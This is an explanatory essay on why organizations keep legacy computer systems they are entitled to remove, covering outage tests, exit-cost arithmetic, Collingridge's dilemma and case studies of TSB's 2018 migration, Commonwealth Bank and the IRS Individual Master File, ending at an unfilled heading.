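# Entrenched Legacy Systems: When Organizations May Remove a System but Cannot, and What This Predicts for AI

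## The right to remove a system and the ability to do it

Large organizations often run computer systems that are decades old. One may hold a bank's account balances or a country's tax records, and thousands of people may rely on it every day. A *legacy system* is an older system that an organization still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (August 2026 version) is based on burden and risk rather than age alone, so a fairly new system can qualify if its contracts have lapsed or if too few of the staff can run it. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) uses an older definition from software research, in which a legacy system has high economic value but grows harder to maintain as its technology ages, its documentation decays and the people who understood it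 leave.

Many organizations want to get rid of such a system and are free to do so, because they own the software or may end the supplier's contract, yet they keep it. The US federal government is a well-documented example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the legacy systems they most needed to modernize. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), the agencies named 69, and the auditors picked out the 11 in the worst state, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Seven of the 11 were operating with known security weaknesses. GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten in 2019, and by February 2025 the agencies had finished modernizing three of them. The oldest system on the new list, at the Department of Defense, was also on the 2019 list and still had no modernization plan.

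Some of this is ordinary neglect. In the UK government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, half of the technology leaders who answered a survey said money set aside for fixing legacy systems often went to something else. The agency that licenses British drivers, for example, moved funds to cover a change in policy on electric vehicles. It is hard to tell from slow progress alone whether an organization cannot remove a system or could but hasn't got round to it.

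The *formal right of removal* is the legal or managerial authority to stop using a system, which may come from ownership, a termination clause, or an official order. The *practical ability to remove* is being able to use that right without losses the organization would refuse to bear. *Entrenchment* is the loss of the practical ability while the formal right stays unchanged. It is a matter of degree, because an organization under enough pressure will accept losses that it would refuse in a normal year. It also differs from *vendor lock-in*, which is dependence on one supplier because leaving costs more than staying on worse terms. A federal agency that wrote its own software in the 1960s has no vendor to leave, but it may still be thoroughly entrenched.

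### Four things that switching off can mean

People use "switch it off" to mean at least four things. An organization can stop a system at once, as it might on finding an intruder in it. It can also change the system's supplier, replace the system with another that does the same job, or stop doing the job altogether. Writing on legacy systems often blurs these. *VAPU* (2025), a paper on using AI to update old software, gives the usual options as disposing of the system, keeping it, and re-engineering or replacing parts of it. "Disposing" there could cover both an organization that no longer needs payroll software and one that has bought a better payroll package.

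Stopping a system at once takes a few seconds but leaves the organization without the function until something else takes over. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security rules for federal computers, and its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems* tells agencies to consider whether an automatic shutdown during an incident would conflict with keeping operations going. Changing the supplier can leave the software in place if another firm can take over the hosting or maintenance. In British local government, however, the UK review found that a small number of companies supply the systems for child social care and elections.

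When most people talk of modernizing a system, they mean replacing it. That involves building or buying a substitute, moving the data and retraining the staff, usually while the old system keeps running. An organization can also do without some of the old system's functions, since parts of many old systems serve needs that no longer exist. Karper and colleagues suggest asking why each feature exists and dropping those whose reasons no longer apply. Hardly any organization could drop the whole of a system that pays pensions.

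Organizations have struggled to remove systems for different reasons. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system in 2018, the new system failed. The US tax agency has spent decades trying to replace its central file of individual taxpayers. After the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of many, VMware's customers wanted to stop depending on a single supplier. Britain's Post Office has tried to leave both its branch accounting system, Horizon, and Fujitsu, the firm that runs it. In power grids and factories, even a brief shutdown can be difficult. Telephone companies ordered to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei could buy from its rivals, but had to keep calls running during the replacement. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it needed other models to do the same work.

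### Stopping in an emergency: the outage test

Whether an organization can stop a system at short notice depends on three things. *Tolerable outage* is how long it can go without the function the system performs. *Replacement time* is how long it takes to put a working substitute in place. *Manual fallback* is the people, skills and equipment needed to perform the function without the system. If replacement time is longer than tolerable outage and there is no manual fallback, the organization cannot use its right to remove the system in an emergency, whatever the terms of its contract.

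Planners and regulators already measure how long an organization can go without a system. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* uses the term "maximum tolerable downtime" for the total time that a system's owner is willing to accept for an outage. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires the banks and insurers it supervises to set an "impact tolerance", expressed as a length of time. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* describes one way to find it, in which a firm supposes that a service is unavailable for some period and judges the harm. If the harm would not threaten the firm's soundness or, for certain firms, the country's financial stability, the firm supposes a longer outage and judges again. If the threat appears at five days, the tolerance lies within five days. The firm has to assume that the disruption happens, so it may not argue that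 a long outage is unlikely.

The NIST guide also explains that replacement time includes the time staff need, after the substitute starts up, to process the work that piled up during the outage. The guide therefore says that the target time for restoring the computers should normally be shorter than the downtime the organization can tolerate.

These tolerances are much shorter than real replacement times. The guide gives a limit of 12 hours or less for the US government's essential functions. Agencies gave GAO completion dates from September 2026 to 2031 for modernizing their worst systems. A system would fail the outage test on those figures even if its owner could tolerate a 50-day outage, which is a hundred times the 12-hour limit.

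Backup arrangements do little to help an organization remove a system, because they restore the same one. An organization can pay for what NIST calls a mirrored site, a second installation identical to the first that gives virtually 100 percent availability, or it can save money with an empty room and some tapes and accept a slower recovery. Either is useful after a fire, but not when the problem is the system itself, because it has a security hole that nobody can close or a supplier that the government has banned. The organization then needs a different system, ready in advance, and few organizations pay to keep one.

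Many organizations get through outages by falling back on manual work. According to the UK review, 123 outages affected the National Health Service in England in 2024, and staff often had to go back to paper. Care suffered, but the hospitals stayed open. One health service technology executive told the reviewers that the response plans are tested regularly because there are so many incidents. This suggests that people who use a reliable system get little practice at working without it.

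The test is based on the assumption that stopping a system does more harm than continuing to run it, but sometimes the reverse is true. The PRA acknowledges that suspending a service may be better than continuing it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that the underlying data are correct. An organization in that position may stop a system that fails the test and accept the loss. The test still identifies the organizations for which that loss will be severe.

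### Leaving by plan

A system that fails the outage test can still go, provided that its owner prepares the substitute while the old system keeps running. The question is then whether leaving is worth the money. *Exit cost* is everything an organization spends or risks in leaving: building, testing, moving data, retraining, running two systems at once, and possible failure. It helps to split it into the part that the organization will certainly spend and the part that it only risks. Leaving pays when

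S × T > C + p × L

where S is the yearly saving from being on the new system, T is the number of years for which the saving will last, C is the certain spending, p is the probability that the change fails, and L is the loss if it does.

Suppose a system costs 5 million a year more than its rival. In year 2 it has few users and few connections, leaving would cost 20 million, and any failure would be small enough to ignore. The saving would pay that back in 4 years. The organization stays, and by year 15 leaving would cost 300 million and carry a 10 percent risk of a failure that would lose 500 million. Adding the expected loss of 50 million brings the total to 350 million, which would take 70 years to pay back. No replacement lasts that long, so the organization would never recover its money, even though the price gap and its right to leave have not changed since year 2.

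Most of the 350 million is certain spending, so payback would still take 60 years with no risk of failure at all. *Rollback*, which means returning to the old system after a failed change, lowers L. If it cut the loss from 500 million to 50 million, payback would fall only to 61 years. Rollback may matter more than this calculation implies, though, because a loss of 500 million could destroy some organizations, and their managers will not treat a one-in-ten chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of 50 million. The calculation also ignores interest. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a saving of 5 million a year is worth only 100 million today, even if it lasts forever.

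The yearly saving from replacing a system usually grows too. The UK review reports that maintaining legacy systems often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern ones, and it cites the British tax authority's contracts for programs in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. If the yearly saving in the invented example had grown from 5 million to 20 million by year 15, payback would take 17 and a half years, which is long but conceivable. An organization becomes entrenched when exit cost rises faster than the yearly saving. By the same arithmetic, a supplier has room to raise its price, since a customer that wants its money back within ten years would stay until the saving reached 35 million a year.

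### What makes leaving more expensive

The rise from 20 million to 300 million is hypothetical, but the causes of such a rise are familiar. The first is interfaces, the connections through which one system passes data to another. The UK review found that many public bodies have no standard way of linking their systems and so build a separate link for each pair. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. Replacing one system means rebuilding and testing every link to it, and some of the systems it connects to may be just as old. Under the British definition, a system counts as legacy IT if it relies on another legacy system. Tight links also make it harder to replace a system one piece at a time. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) describes a system that is used at many sites and has more than 1,500 web pages. Many of the pages are similar in structure but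 differ in detail, so an engineer cannot convert one and assume the same method will work for the rest.

Those differences of detail are often rules that nobody wrote down. Over the years programmers add exceptions for a particular customer, a change in the law, or a plant that reports its fuel in unusual units. The builders of a replacement must find the exceptions that still matter and reproduce them, but users can tell them only part of what they need to know. Karper and colleagues worked with an energy company that wanted to renew the applications it used to check emissions data for official reports. They consulted 14 users, technical staff and managers, wrote 105 requirements for the new system, and asked for judgments on each. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. People agreed almost completely that the requirements were clear (0.94)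 and met a real need (0.90). Agreement on whether the old systems already did what each requirement described was only 0.45. On that question, no requirement got the same answer from everybody, and only half got a majority answer.

This case covers one company and one kind of software, and some of the disagreement arose because offices in different countries ran different applications. The interviews also dwelt on what people wanted next, which the participants later thought was probably a mistake. But the company had little documentation, so it would have had to rely on these people. A team that started building from their answers would have left out things the old software did and learned of the omissions after the switch. Undocumented rules therefore raise both the certain spending, because investigation takes months, and the probability of failure.

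Staff turnover makes the investigation harder each year. Two of GAO's 11 systems, both at the Treasury, use COBOL and assembly language, which is code close to the machine's own instructions, and GAO reports that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them. A replacement project needs these people both to keep the old system running and to explain it to the builders of the new one. After they retire, an outside contractor can keep the system running but will have more trouble explaining it, because someone who knows COBOL well may not know why the program treats accounts opened before a certain date differently.

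Stored data grows every day that a system is in use, and replacing the system means converting the old records into the form the new one expects, including records that follow conventions the organization gave up long ago. The UK review found that British councils struggle to connect their data because legacy suppliers put up barriers or charge so much for access. Data also complicates rollback, because an organization that returns to the old system a week after the new one goes live has to copy back the transactions made since then or lose them. A library could probably re-enter a week of loans, but a bank could not accept losing a week of payments.

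Certification is the formal approval that an organization needs from a regulator, an auditor or a safety body before it may use a system for certain purposes. It covers only the system that was examined, so a replacement needs its own approval. The energy company's reports went to governments as well as to its own plants, and outside auditors required the process behind them to be transparent. A new application could not have replaced the old one if the auditors could not follow its method, even if it produced better figures.

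Delay raises each of these costs and uses up the money needed to meet them. The UK review describes the effect as compounding, because each postponement lets more systems become legacy and makes the eventual work more complex and expensive. Some of the bodies it examined, including the health service in England and the department that pays benefits, spend as much as 70 to 85 percent of their technology budgets on upkeep.

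### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the same pattern for whole technologies in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution and leaded fuel. Today the trouble is easy to see, but the car is very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes the difficulty to interdependence. Other technologies develop around the first, so changing one means changing many, which is the interface problem on the scale of a society. *Social Control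 of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political cause. Groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct later attempts at control.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and favored decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. For an organization with an unwanted system, this is close to exit cost. When nobody can know that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs. He also identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure as features of technologies that are hard to correct.

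Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes ahead. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have priced a system for monitoring it. Speed is also sometimes worth more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy concludes that prediction is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908, because people had lived with cars for most of a century.

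On this point Croy seems to be right, at least about organizations and their software. The buyer of a new accounting system cannot know which interfaces will be built around it, but after 60 years of business computing, the buyer can be fairly sure that some will. That is enough to justify paying early on for written rules, standard connections and a tested way to get the data out, so ignorance is a weaker excuse here than it was for the car. The other half of the dilemma still holds, since the GAO lists are full of systems whose faults have been known for years.

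The same question now arises for AI. People have power over AI systems partly because they can withdraw the systems' access to data, tools and computers. If an organization lets an AI system accumulate interfaces, unwritten rules and the only working knowledge of a job, the organization may keep the full legal right to withdraw that access but lose the practical ability to do so.

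## Mainframe core banking and the TSB migration of 2018

A core banking system is the software in which a bank keeps its customers' accounts. Its central ledger holds the balance of every account and the entries that produced it. Other systems connect to the ledger through interfaces. When a customer pays by card, for example, the card system has to check the balance and then record the payment. Cash machines, branch counters, the mobile app and the national payment networks also add entries.

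Much of the remaining work happens at night in a batch run, a fixed sequence of programs that goes through the accounts one after another. The programs update balances, add interest, send customers' regular payments, and produce files for accountants and regulators. The run has to finish by morning. Each program relies on the output of earlier ones, so a bank cannot easily replace one step.

Many large banks do all this on a mainframe, a large central computer designed to process huge numbers of transactions with very little downtime. Much of the software is written in COBOL, a business language that suits the job well enough because it handles decimal amounts exactly. The trouble is that the programs have been running for a long time and people have rarely had to look inside them. According to the financial research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich's 2026 article *Even AI can’t take down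 the mainframe*, a bank can move to the newest mainframe over a long weekend without rewriting its applications. Moving them to the cloud, which consists of rented computers in a provider's data centers, often takes a massive recoding effort.

Banks that grew through decades of acquisitions have many exceptions to their standard account rules, and the code is the only complete record of them. Suppose that in 1988 a bank takes over a small lender whose savers receive their interest every March, rounded down to the penny. A programmer adds a few lines so that those accounts keep their old terms. The bank's manual still gives December as the payment month, the programmer retires, and 3,000 of the accounts stay open. A team that builds a new system from the manual will pay those savers the wrong amount at the wrong time. The bank can catch the error by running the same transactions through both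 systems for some months and comparing the balances, but then somebody has to explain every difference, and some will be old mistakes that the bank doesn't want to copy.

Few banks seem to be in a hurry to move off the mainframe. Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 15 technology professionals at banks in North America, Britain and continental Europe between December 2025 and February 2026. Thirteen percent planned to move everything off the mainframe, and another 13 percent planned to phase it out. A further 27 percent planned to modernize their applications but keep them on the mainframe, and 20 percent planned to maintain what they had. Because 13 percent of this sample is only two people, the survey supports little more than the claim that a minority plan to leave. Executives at the largest banks preferred to move about 5 percent of applications off the mainframe each year, and the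 latest AI tools were not yet driving their decisions. Moving 5 percent of the original total each year would take 20 years, while moving 5 percent of whatever remained would leave more than a third of the applications on the mainframe after that time.

### TSB's contract with Lloyds

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014 with about 5.2 million customers and no core banking system of its own, so it rented Lloyds's. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which sets out its findings against TSB, the bank could stay on the Lloyds platform for up to ten years, until July 2024. It could also leave early, either by having an outside firm run a copy of the platform (a "carve-out") or by migrating to a different one.

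TSB wanted to leave the Lloyds platform even though it was stable and could support everything a large retail bank sells. The contract would eventually run out. In the meantime, according to TSB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018*, product changes were slow, and Lloyds, a competitor, set their cost, timing and pace. The PRA also made TSB hold extra capital against the risk of depending on another major bank, and TSB hoped that moving would release that capital.

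In December 2014 outside advisers recommended the copy, and the board agreed, provided that it made economic sense. Copying preserves a bank's rules even when they exist only in code, but it would also have left TSB with the same old software.

Three months later the Spanish bank Sabadell made a bid for TSB. Sabadell had already moved seven banks it had bought onto its own platform, Proteo, and it estimated in its offer document that moving TSB would save about £160 million a year before tax. TSB's advisers had not considered a move to Proteo. Sabadell had never adapted Proteo for Britain, so its technology subsidiary, SABIS, was to build a British version called Proteo4UK, install it in new data centers, and run it afterwards.

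TSB's directors made migration their preferred route in December 2015, but they kept the right to a copy until they had more assurance that the new platform would work. Their minutes record the fear that TSB would give up that right, find the migration unworkable, and end up "without an IT infrastructure".

### A late program and a smaller test

TSB's planners took the end of 2017 as the deadline and fitted the work into the time available. Their first full plan, adopted in March 2016, set the move for 5 November 2017, although the program was already several months behind. On 20 September 2017 the bank gave up that date and admitted it had chosen it on "very little information". Nine days later it announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before the board approved a new plan. That plan slipped too, and TSB eventually settled on 22 April 2018.

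The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British banks treat their customers, explains how TSB met the April date. The bank ran tests in parallel that it had planned to run in sequence, reduced the scope of some, and postponed some banking functions until after the move. It never properly investigated why the work kept falling behind.

The reduced test of Proteo4UK's data centers turned out to matter a great deal. The platform ran in two centers that shared the work, so that either could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy load, to learn, for example, how many customers could log in at once. Around the end of February 2018, its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. According to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, this was to avoid interrupting the cash machines.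 Some services already ran on the new platform, and testing both centers could have disrupted them.

The staff considered the risk of running the test but overlooked the risk of skipping it. They saw skipping it as a purely technical decision, so they made it informally, kept no record and did not take it to the committee responsible. The final test report noted the gap in testing for internet and mobile banking, but the memo on the testing did not point it out. The report arrived on the afternoon of 17 April, and the next day the directors met to consider the 972-page case for going ahead.

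TSB also did not insist on the data centers' design documents, which might have revealed a fault. It agreed to accept configuration documents instead, but nobody could use these to check whether SABIS had built what it had designed. In February 2018 TSB stopped asking for the full set of configuration documents too. A bank that replaces an old system because nobody can fully explain it may therefore launch a new one that nobody can fully explain either.

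### The weekend of 22 April 2018

TSB started moving its data on Friday 20 April and had its internet, telephone and mobile banking running on the new platform by early Sunday evening. At 7 p.m. it took internet and mobile banking down again because some customers could see other people's accounts. It restored them at 2 a.m. on Monday, but part of the platform was using enormous amounts of memory. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, customers tried to log in about 900,000 times that day. About 10 percent of attempts succeeded on the website and 65 to 80 percent on the mobile app, but almost half of the payments attempted on the app failed.

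Customers who could not log in telephoned the bank or went to a branch. TSB had prepared for 50 percent more calls than usual, but a configuration fault left it with about a quarter of its telephone lines. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70 percent gave up. In the branches, staff could not print withdrawal slips or use chip-and-pin to identify customers. The worst was over by Thursday 26 April, but some faults lasted for weeks, and the bank did not return to normal service until 10 December. According to TechRadar's *TSB hit with £330m bill following major IT outage*, up to 1.9 million customers were unable to use digital banking.

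TSB moved around eight million customer records accurately, the overnight batch runs finished, and debit cards and cash machines mostly worked as normal. The migration failed in the layers between the ledger and the customers, where the two data centers had different settings and parts of the system lacked capacity. The old system's unwritten rules, which are the usual explanation for why banks keep their mainframes, were not the main cause. This fits TSB's approach, since it was moving its accounts onto a platform that already handled accounts in Spain rather than reproducing the Lloyds software.

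### No way back

TSB could not return to its old system after the bad launch, for reasons that were partly contractual and partly technical. On 10 April, 12 days before the launch, the board approved the formal notice to Lloyds that TSB would leave by migration. By giving it, TSB surrendered the right to a copy of the Lloyds platform, which it could otherwise have kept until March 2019, and could no longer rely on the platform in the long term. Once the data had moved, there was only a very short time in which anyone could have stopped the shutdown of TSB's service on the old platform. British regulators now require banks to draw up exit plans for important suppliers, but a plan for leaving a platform does not provide a way to return to it.

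The directors had seen this danger in 2015 and planned to keep the copy until the new platform was shown to work. But they gave up the copy before the load tests had finished, so they never had that proof. It would have been sensible to wait in February, since TSB could have stayed with Lloyds for another six years.

TSB is a clear case for the outage test. The bank judged that losing the services of Lloyds or SABIS for more than 24 hours would materially harm its business. Replacement took from December 2015 to April 2018, about 850 times as long, not counting the months of repairs. The manual fallback was weak because staff in the branches and call centers depended on the platform that was failing. If Lloyds's system had suddenly become unsafe in 2016, TSB would have had a contractual right to leave it but no other system to move to.

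TSB survived more than 24 hours of severe disruption, but the failure was partial. If card payments and cash machines had also stopped, customers would have had no access to their money. The Prudential Regulation Authority was concerned that a loss of confidence could lead customers to withdraw their deposits.

### What leaving cost

TSB received 225,492 complaints about the migration in the year after the launch, equivalent to about 4.3 percent of its customers, and paid £32.7 million in redress. The most common payment was £150. TSB (2019) reported that about 80,000 customers switched their accounts to another bank in 2018, compared with 50,000 in 2017. Criminals took advantage of the confusion, and the bank had to refund many victims of fraud. It counted £330.2 million in costs and lost income after the migration, including £125.2 million for redress, corrections and the staff to handle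 them, and £122.4 million for extra staff and advisers to repair the systems.

In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, each after a 30 percent discount for settling. The following April the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) faults him for relying on a letter from SABIS about its readiness, although parts of the letter described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done.

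| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Preparing the migration | 417.3 |
| Payment from Lloyds when TSB gave notice | −318.3 |
| Costs and lost income after the migration | 330.2 |
| Fines on the bank | 48.7 |
| Net cost | 477.9 |

TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS, but Sabadell owned both companies, so this moved the loss within the group without reducing it.

Even so, leaving may have paid for itself. If Sabadell's forecast saving of £160 million a year was right, TSB would recover its net cost of £477.9 million in three years, or in five if Lloyds had paid nothing. Without the failure, payback would have taken about seven months. These figures depend on a forecast that a bidder made to justify its bid, and they leave out customers' time and worry and the worst loss TSB risked, a run on a young bank. But they suggest that TSB was not deeply entrenched. It had been independent for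 less than four years, and its supplier was willing to pay it to go. A bank that had to move 40 years of its own exceptions would have neither advantage.

TSB already plans to replace its new platform, Proteo4UK. Sabadell sold TSB to Santander, another Spanish bank, and TSB joined the group on 30 April 2026. The High Court is due to consider the legal transfer of the business on 15 February 2027. If it approves, the transfer should take effect on 22 March, and TSB plans to move its customers' accounts to Santander's systems in the second half of 2027. Proteo4UK will then have been in use for a little over nine years, long enough to recover the cost if the savings were anything like the forecast. Both changes of core system came about because TSB had a new owner with its own platform.

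### The dispute over the cause

TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate the failure and published the 262-page review in November 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*, the lawyers concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. They criticized the directors for taking no independent advice on the project as a whole, and found that nobody had shown the board the alternatives to moving almost everything in one weekend.

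The board accepted some of this and rejected the rest. In the statement TSB (2019) issued with the review, the directors blamed much of the disruption on the data centers, which SABIS should have set up identically but had not. They said they had approved the launch because the evidence indicated that the bank was ready: nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. The former chief executive, Paul Pester, accused the lawyers of a "scattergun approach", according to City A.M.'s *TSB IT meltdown*. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 known defects at launch, while TSB's own analysis, as Tech Monitor reported, found 4,396.

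The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since the directors named the fault and the lawyers explained why nobody had found it. The Financial Conduct Authority later concluded that a test of both data centers would probably have revealed it. The regulators' findings support part of the directors' defense, because nobody told them plainly that the test had shrunk. But the directors did know that the program had run late from the start and missed its first date, and they could have asked why without any technical knowledge. The pilot offered little reassurance, because a trial with 1,600 people could not show what would happen when customers tried to log in 900,000 times in a day.

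### Moving everyone at once, or in groups

In a single-event migration, a bank moves all its customers to the new system at once, usually over a weekend. In a phased migration, it moves them in groups while the old system keeps running for the rest. Slaughter and May described the single-event method as the "fastest, cheapest and least complex", provided that the bank understands the risks and tests thoroughly.

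TSB gave four reasons for migrating mostly in a single event. A phased migration would be difficult between platforms run by two different companies, it would cost more, and TSB believed that Lloyds was resistant to it. It would also split customers' accounts between the two systems, so that someone with a current account on one and a mortgage on the other could no longer see both in one place.

TSB launched some parts early, including the mobile app, cash machines and a payment service, and its board has described the migration as staged. But it divided the work by function, not by customer, so the first day all its customers used the whole platform was also the day it lost the old one. The early launches may have given false comfort, because those services were simpler than the ones still to come. When they ran into trouble, TSB treated the problems as normal for a new service.

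IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, contrasted this with a migration it had worked on at another financial firm. The team there ran several trial migrations, reversed each one and fixed what went wrong, then opened the new system to its own members, other staff and selected customers before anyone else. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports TSB's objection that IBM wrote its criticisms after only three days on the job. That is a fair complaint about IBM's diagnosis of the faults, but it does not affect the comparison of methods.

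Phasing mainly reduces the loss from a failure, the L in the earlier calculation. Had TSB moved 1 percent of its customers first, a fault would have hit about 52,000 people, and the call centers could probably have coped. A fault that appears only under heavy load might not have shown up until a later group moved, but TSB could then have stopped with most customers still on the old system. However, the bank would have had to pay for two systems and keep them consistent for months or years. Phasing also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the old system. TSB had only its belief about what Lloyds would accept, and Slaughter and May concluded that TSB had not given enough thought to whether a single event was the right choice.

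### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In 2008 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's four largest banks, decided to replace core software dating from the 1960s with a product from the German firm SAP, in four stages, according to techpartner.news' *Commonwealth Bank to invest $580 million on IT refresh*. It moved customer records first, then personal accounts, then business accounts and lending. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that the budget rose from A$580 million to A$1.1 billion, partly because the bank added two subsidiaries and new functions, and that the work took a year longer than planned.

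By that point the bank had more than 11 million accounts on the new platform, and Banking Day's *CBA blocks out IT rivals* later reported that only 45,000 remained to be moved. At the 2012 annual meeting the chief executive, Ian Narev, declared the work done after five years and more than A$1 billion. iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* (2012) reported that all retail and business customers had their deposit and transaction accounts on the new system, though the bank had not yet disclosed the final cost. The bank announced a profit of A$7.1 billion for the same year.

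A very large bank can remove a core system that has been in place for more than 40 years, as Commonwealth Bank did. It paid nearly twice its estimate, which it could afford. Unlike TSB, it controlled both the old system and the new one, so no other company could set a date for switching off the old one, and the bank was able to take five years.

It did not get rid of the mainframe. The SAP software ran on a mainframe until October 2025, when the bank moved to a newer SAP version on Amazon's cloud, according to iTnews' *How CBA unlocked 90 percent of its customer and transaction data*. Infrastructure costs fell by 30 percent. The first project had removed the old software and its unwritten rules, and the second removed the machines. Banks that say they are "leaving the mainframe" may mean either change, and the second is much easier after the first.

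Commonwealth Bank's 2025 migration ended in a single cutover, as TSB's had, and it worked. According to the bank's own account, *Align, focus and believe* (2026), the migration took 18 months after several years of evaluation. The bank assigned 54 crews to testing and held five dress rehearsals instead of the planned three. It allowed eight hours for the final switch, which had taken banks of similar size more than 30, and the core was fully offline for three hours. The account does not give a total cost.

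Customers could still use the bank during those three hours. The new platform came with a separate layer meant to keep the mobile app available during planned outages, so that somebody finishing a night shift can still pay for petrol. This fallback lengthens the time the bank can go without its core system. It can cover a planned overnight switch of a few hours, but not the 18 months the bank would need to repeat the move if it ever had to abandon the new system in a hurry.

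## The US tax agency's Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, owns the Individual Master File and has wanted to replace it for decades. TSB's old platform belonged to a competitor, but no supplier can raise the price of keeping the Individual Master File or set a deadline for leaving it. The case therefore shows whether an organization can become entrenched without a vendor.

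The Individual Master File is the official record of individual taxpayers' accounts. It dates from the 1960s and runs on programs written in COBOL and assembly language. Assembly code is typically tied to the hardware it was written for, as GAO noted in 2016. Virtually all the agency's applications depend directly or indirectly on output from the file, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). One of them, which employees use to work on active tax cases, retrieves data from the master files and posts updates back to them. This application has more than 60,000 daily users, according to IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), former commissioner John Koskinen recalled trying to modernize without changing the master file, which he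 said "turns out to be very difficult".

The IRS could not operate for long without the Individual Master File. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported in *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) that the agency issued 36.5 million refunds in the first 33 days of the season, averaging $3,742. An outage of the same length would have delayed about $137 billion in refunds. Staff could not have done the work by hand, since the agency had received 51.5 million returns and the unit that processes them had brought in only 42 percent of the people it was allowed to hire. The current effort to replace the file began in 2009 and will take 19 years even if the IRS meets its latest target.

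### Law changes and the filing season

The tax file is harder to replace because it has to keep changing while the work goes on. Congress keeps changing the tax law, and the IRS has to update its programs before people start filing. In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which created new deductions for tips and overtime pay, among other things. The next filing season opened on 26 January 2026. TIGTA checked six of the new or modified rules for electronic returns and found that all of them worked, but the programming for paper returns was not ready until mid-February. At the end of that month about 630,000 returns were waiting, up from 330,000 a year earlier, although taxpayers had sent in only about half as many paper returns. Hiring shortfalls also contributed to the backlog.

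During a replacement, programmers may have to make each change twice, in the old code and in the new. They also have few opportunities to switch to the new code, since a failure during the filing season could delay millions of refunds. A project only a few weeks late can therefore lose most of a year. The IRS faced this problem with a new processing engine meant to move the core of the file into a modern programming language. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) calls the wider program one of the most complex modernizations in the federal government. The agency decided to wait until after the 2025 season. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) puts the cost of waiting at up to $70 million, about a quarter of what the program spent in fiscal year 2024. The delay was probably worth the money,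 given what TSB paid for launching before it was ready.

### CADE and CADE 2

Congress set up a special account to fund IRS modernization in fiscal 1997, and since 1998 the agency has been allowed to spend modernization money only on new systems, not on running old ones. The leading early project was the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program*. The IRS intended it to be a faster, more secure replacement for the master file. In 2004 a GAO official called CADE the "linchpin" of the modernization effort because most other systems depended on the master file's data.

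CADE did not replace the file, and in 2009 the IRS began its current effort, CADE 2. It divided the work into stages called transition states. The second stage was to replace selected functions of the file by 2014. GAO reported in 2021 that the IRS had changed its plans several times and moved that date to 2023. The agency later split the stage into separate projects, including the new processing engine.

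| Plan | Promised date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace selected functions | 2014, later 2023 | New engine in use from mid-2025 |
| Replace the whole file (plan reported in 2021) | 2030 | IRS suspended key projects in 2022 and had no date |
| Replace the whole file (plan in September 2024) | Fiscal 2028 | IRS paused the program in March 2025 |
| Retire the file (2026) | 2028 | Work continues |

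The 2022 suspension covered two projects that were essential to replacing the file. IRS officials said they had shifted resources to higher priorities and assigned the staff to other projects, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*.

By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on the replacement. The project has produced a database that holds copies of account information, and since January 2026 other systems have been able to request data from it through standard connections. This should eventually make the file easier to remove, because applications that read from the new database don't need to know how the file stores its records. The new engine has also run two critical processing steps since mid-2025, but the IRS still relies on the old assembly code for much of the processing.

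### The pause of 2025 and the position in 2026

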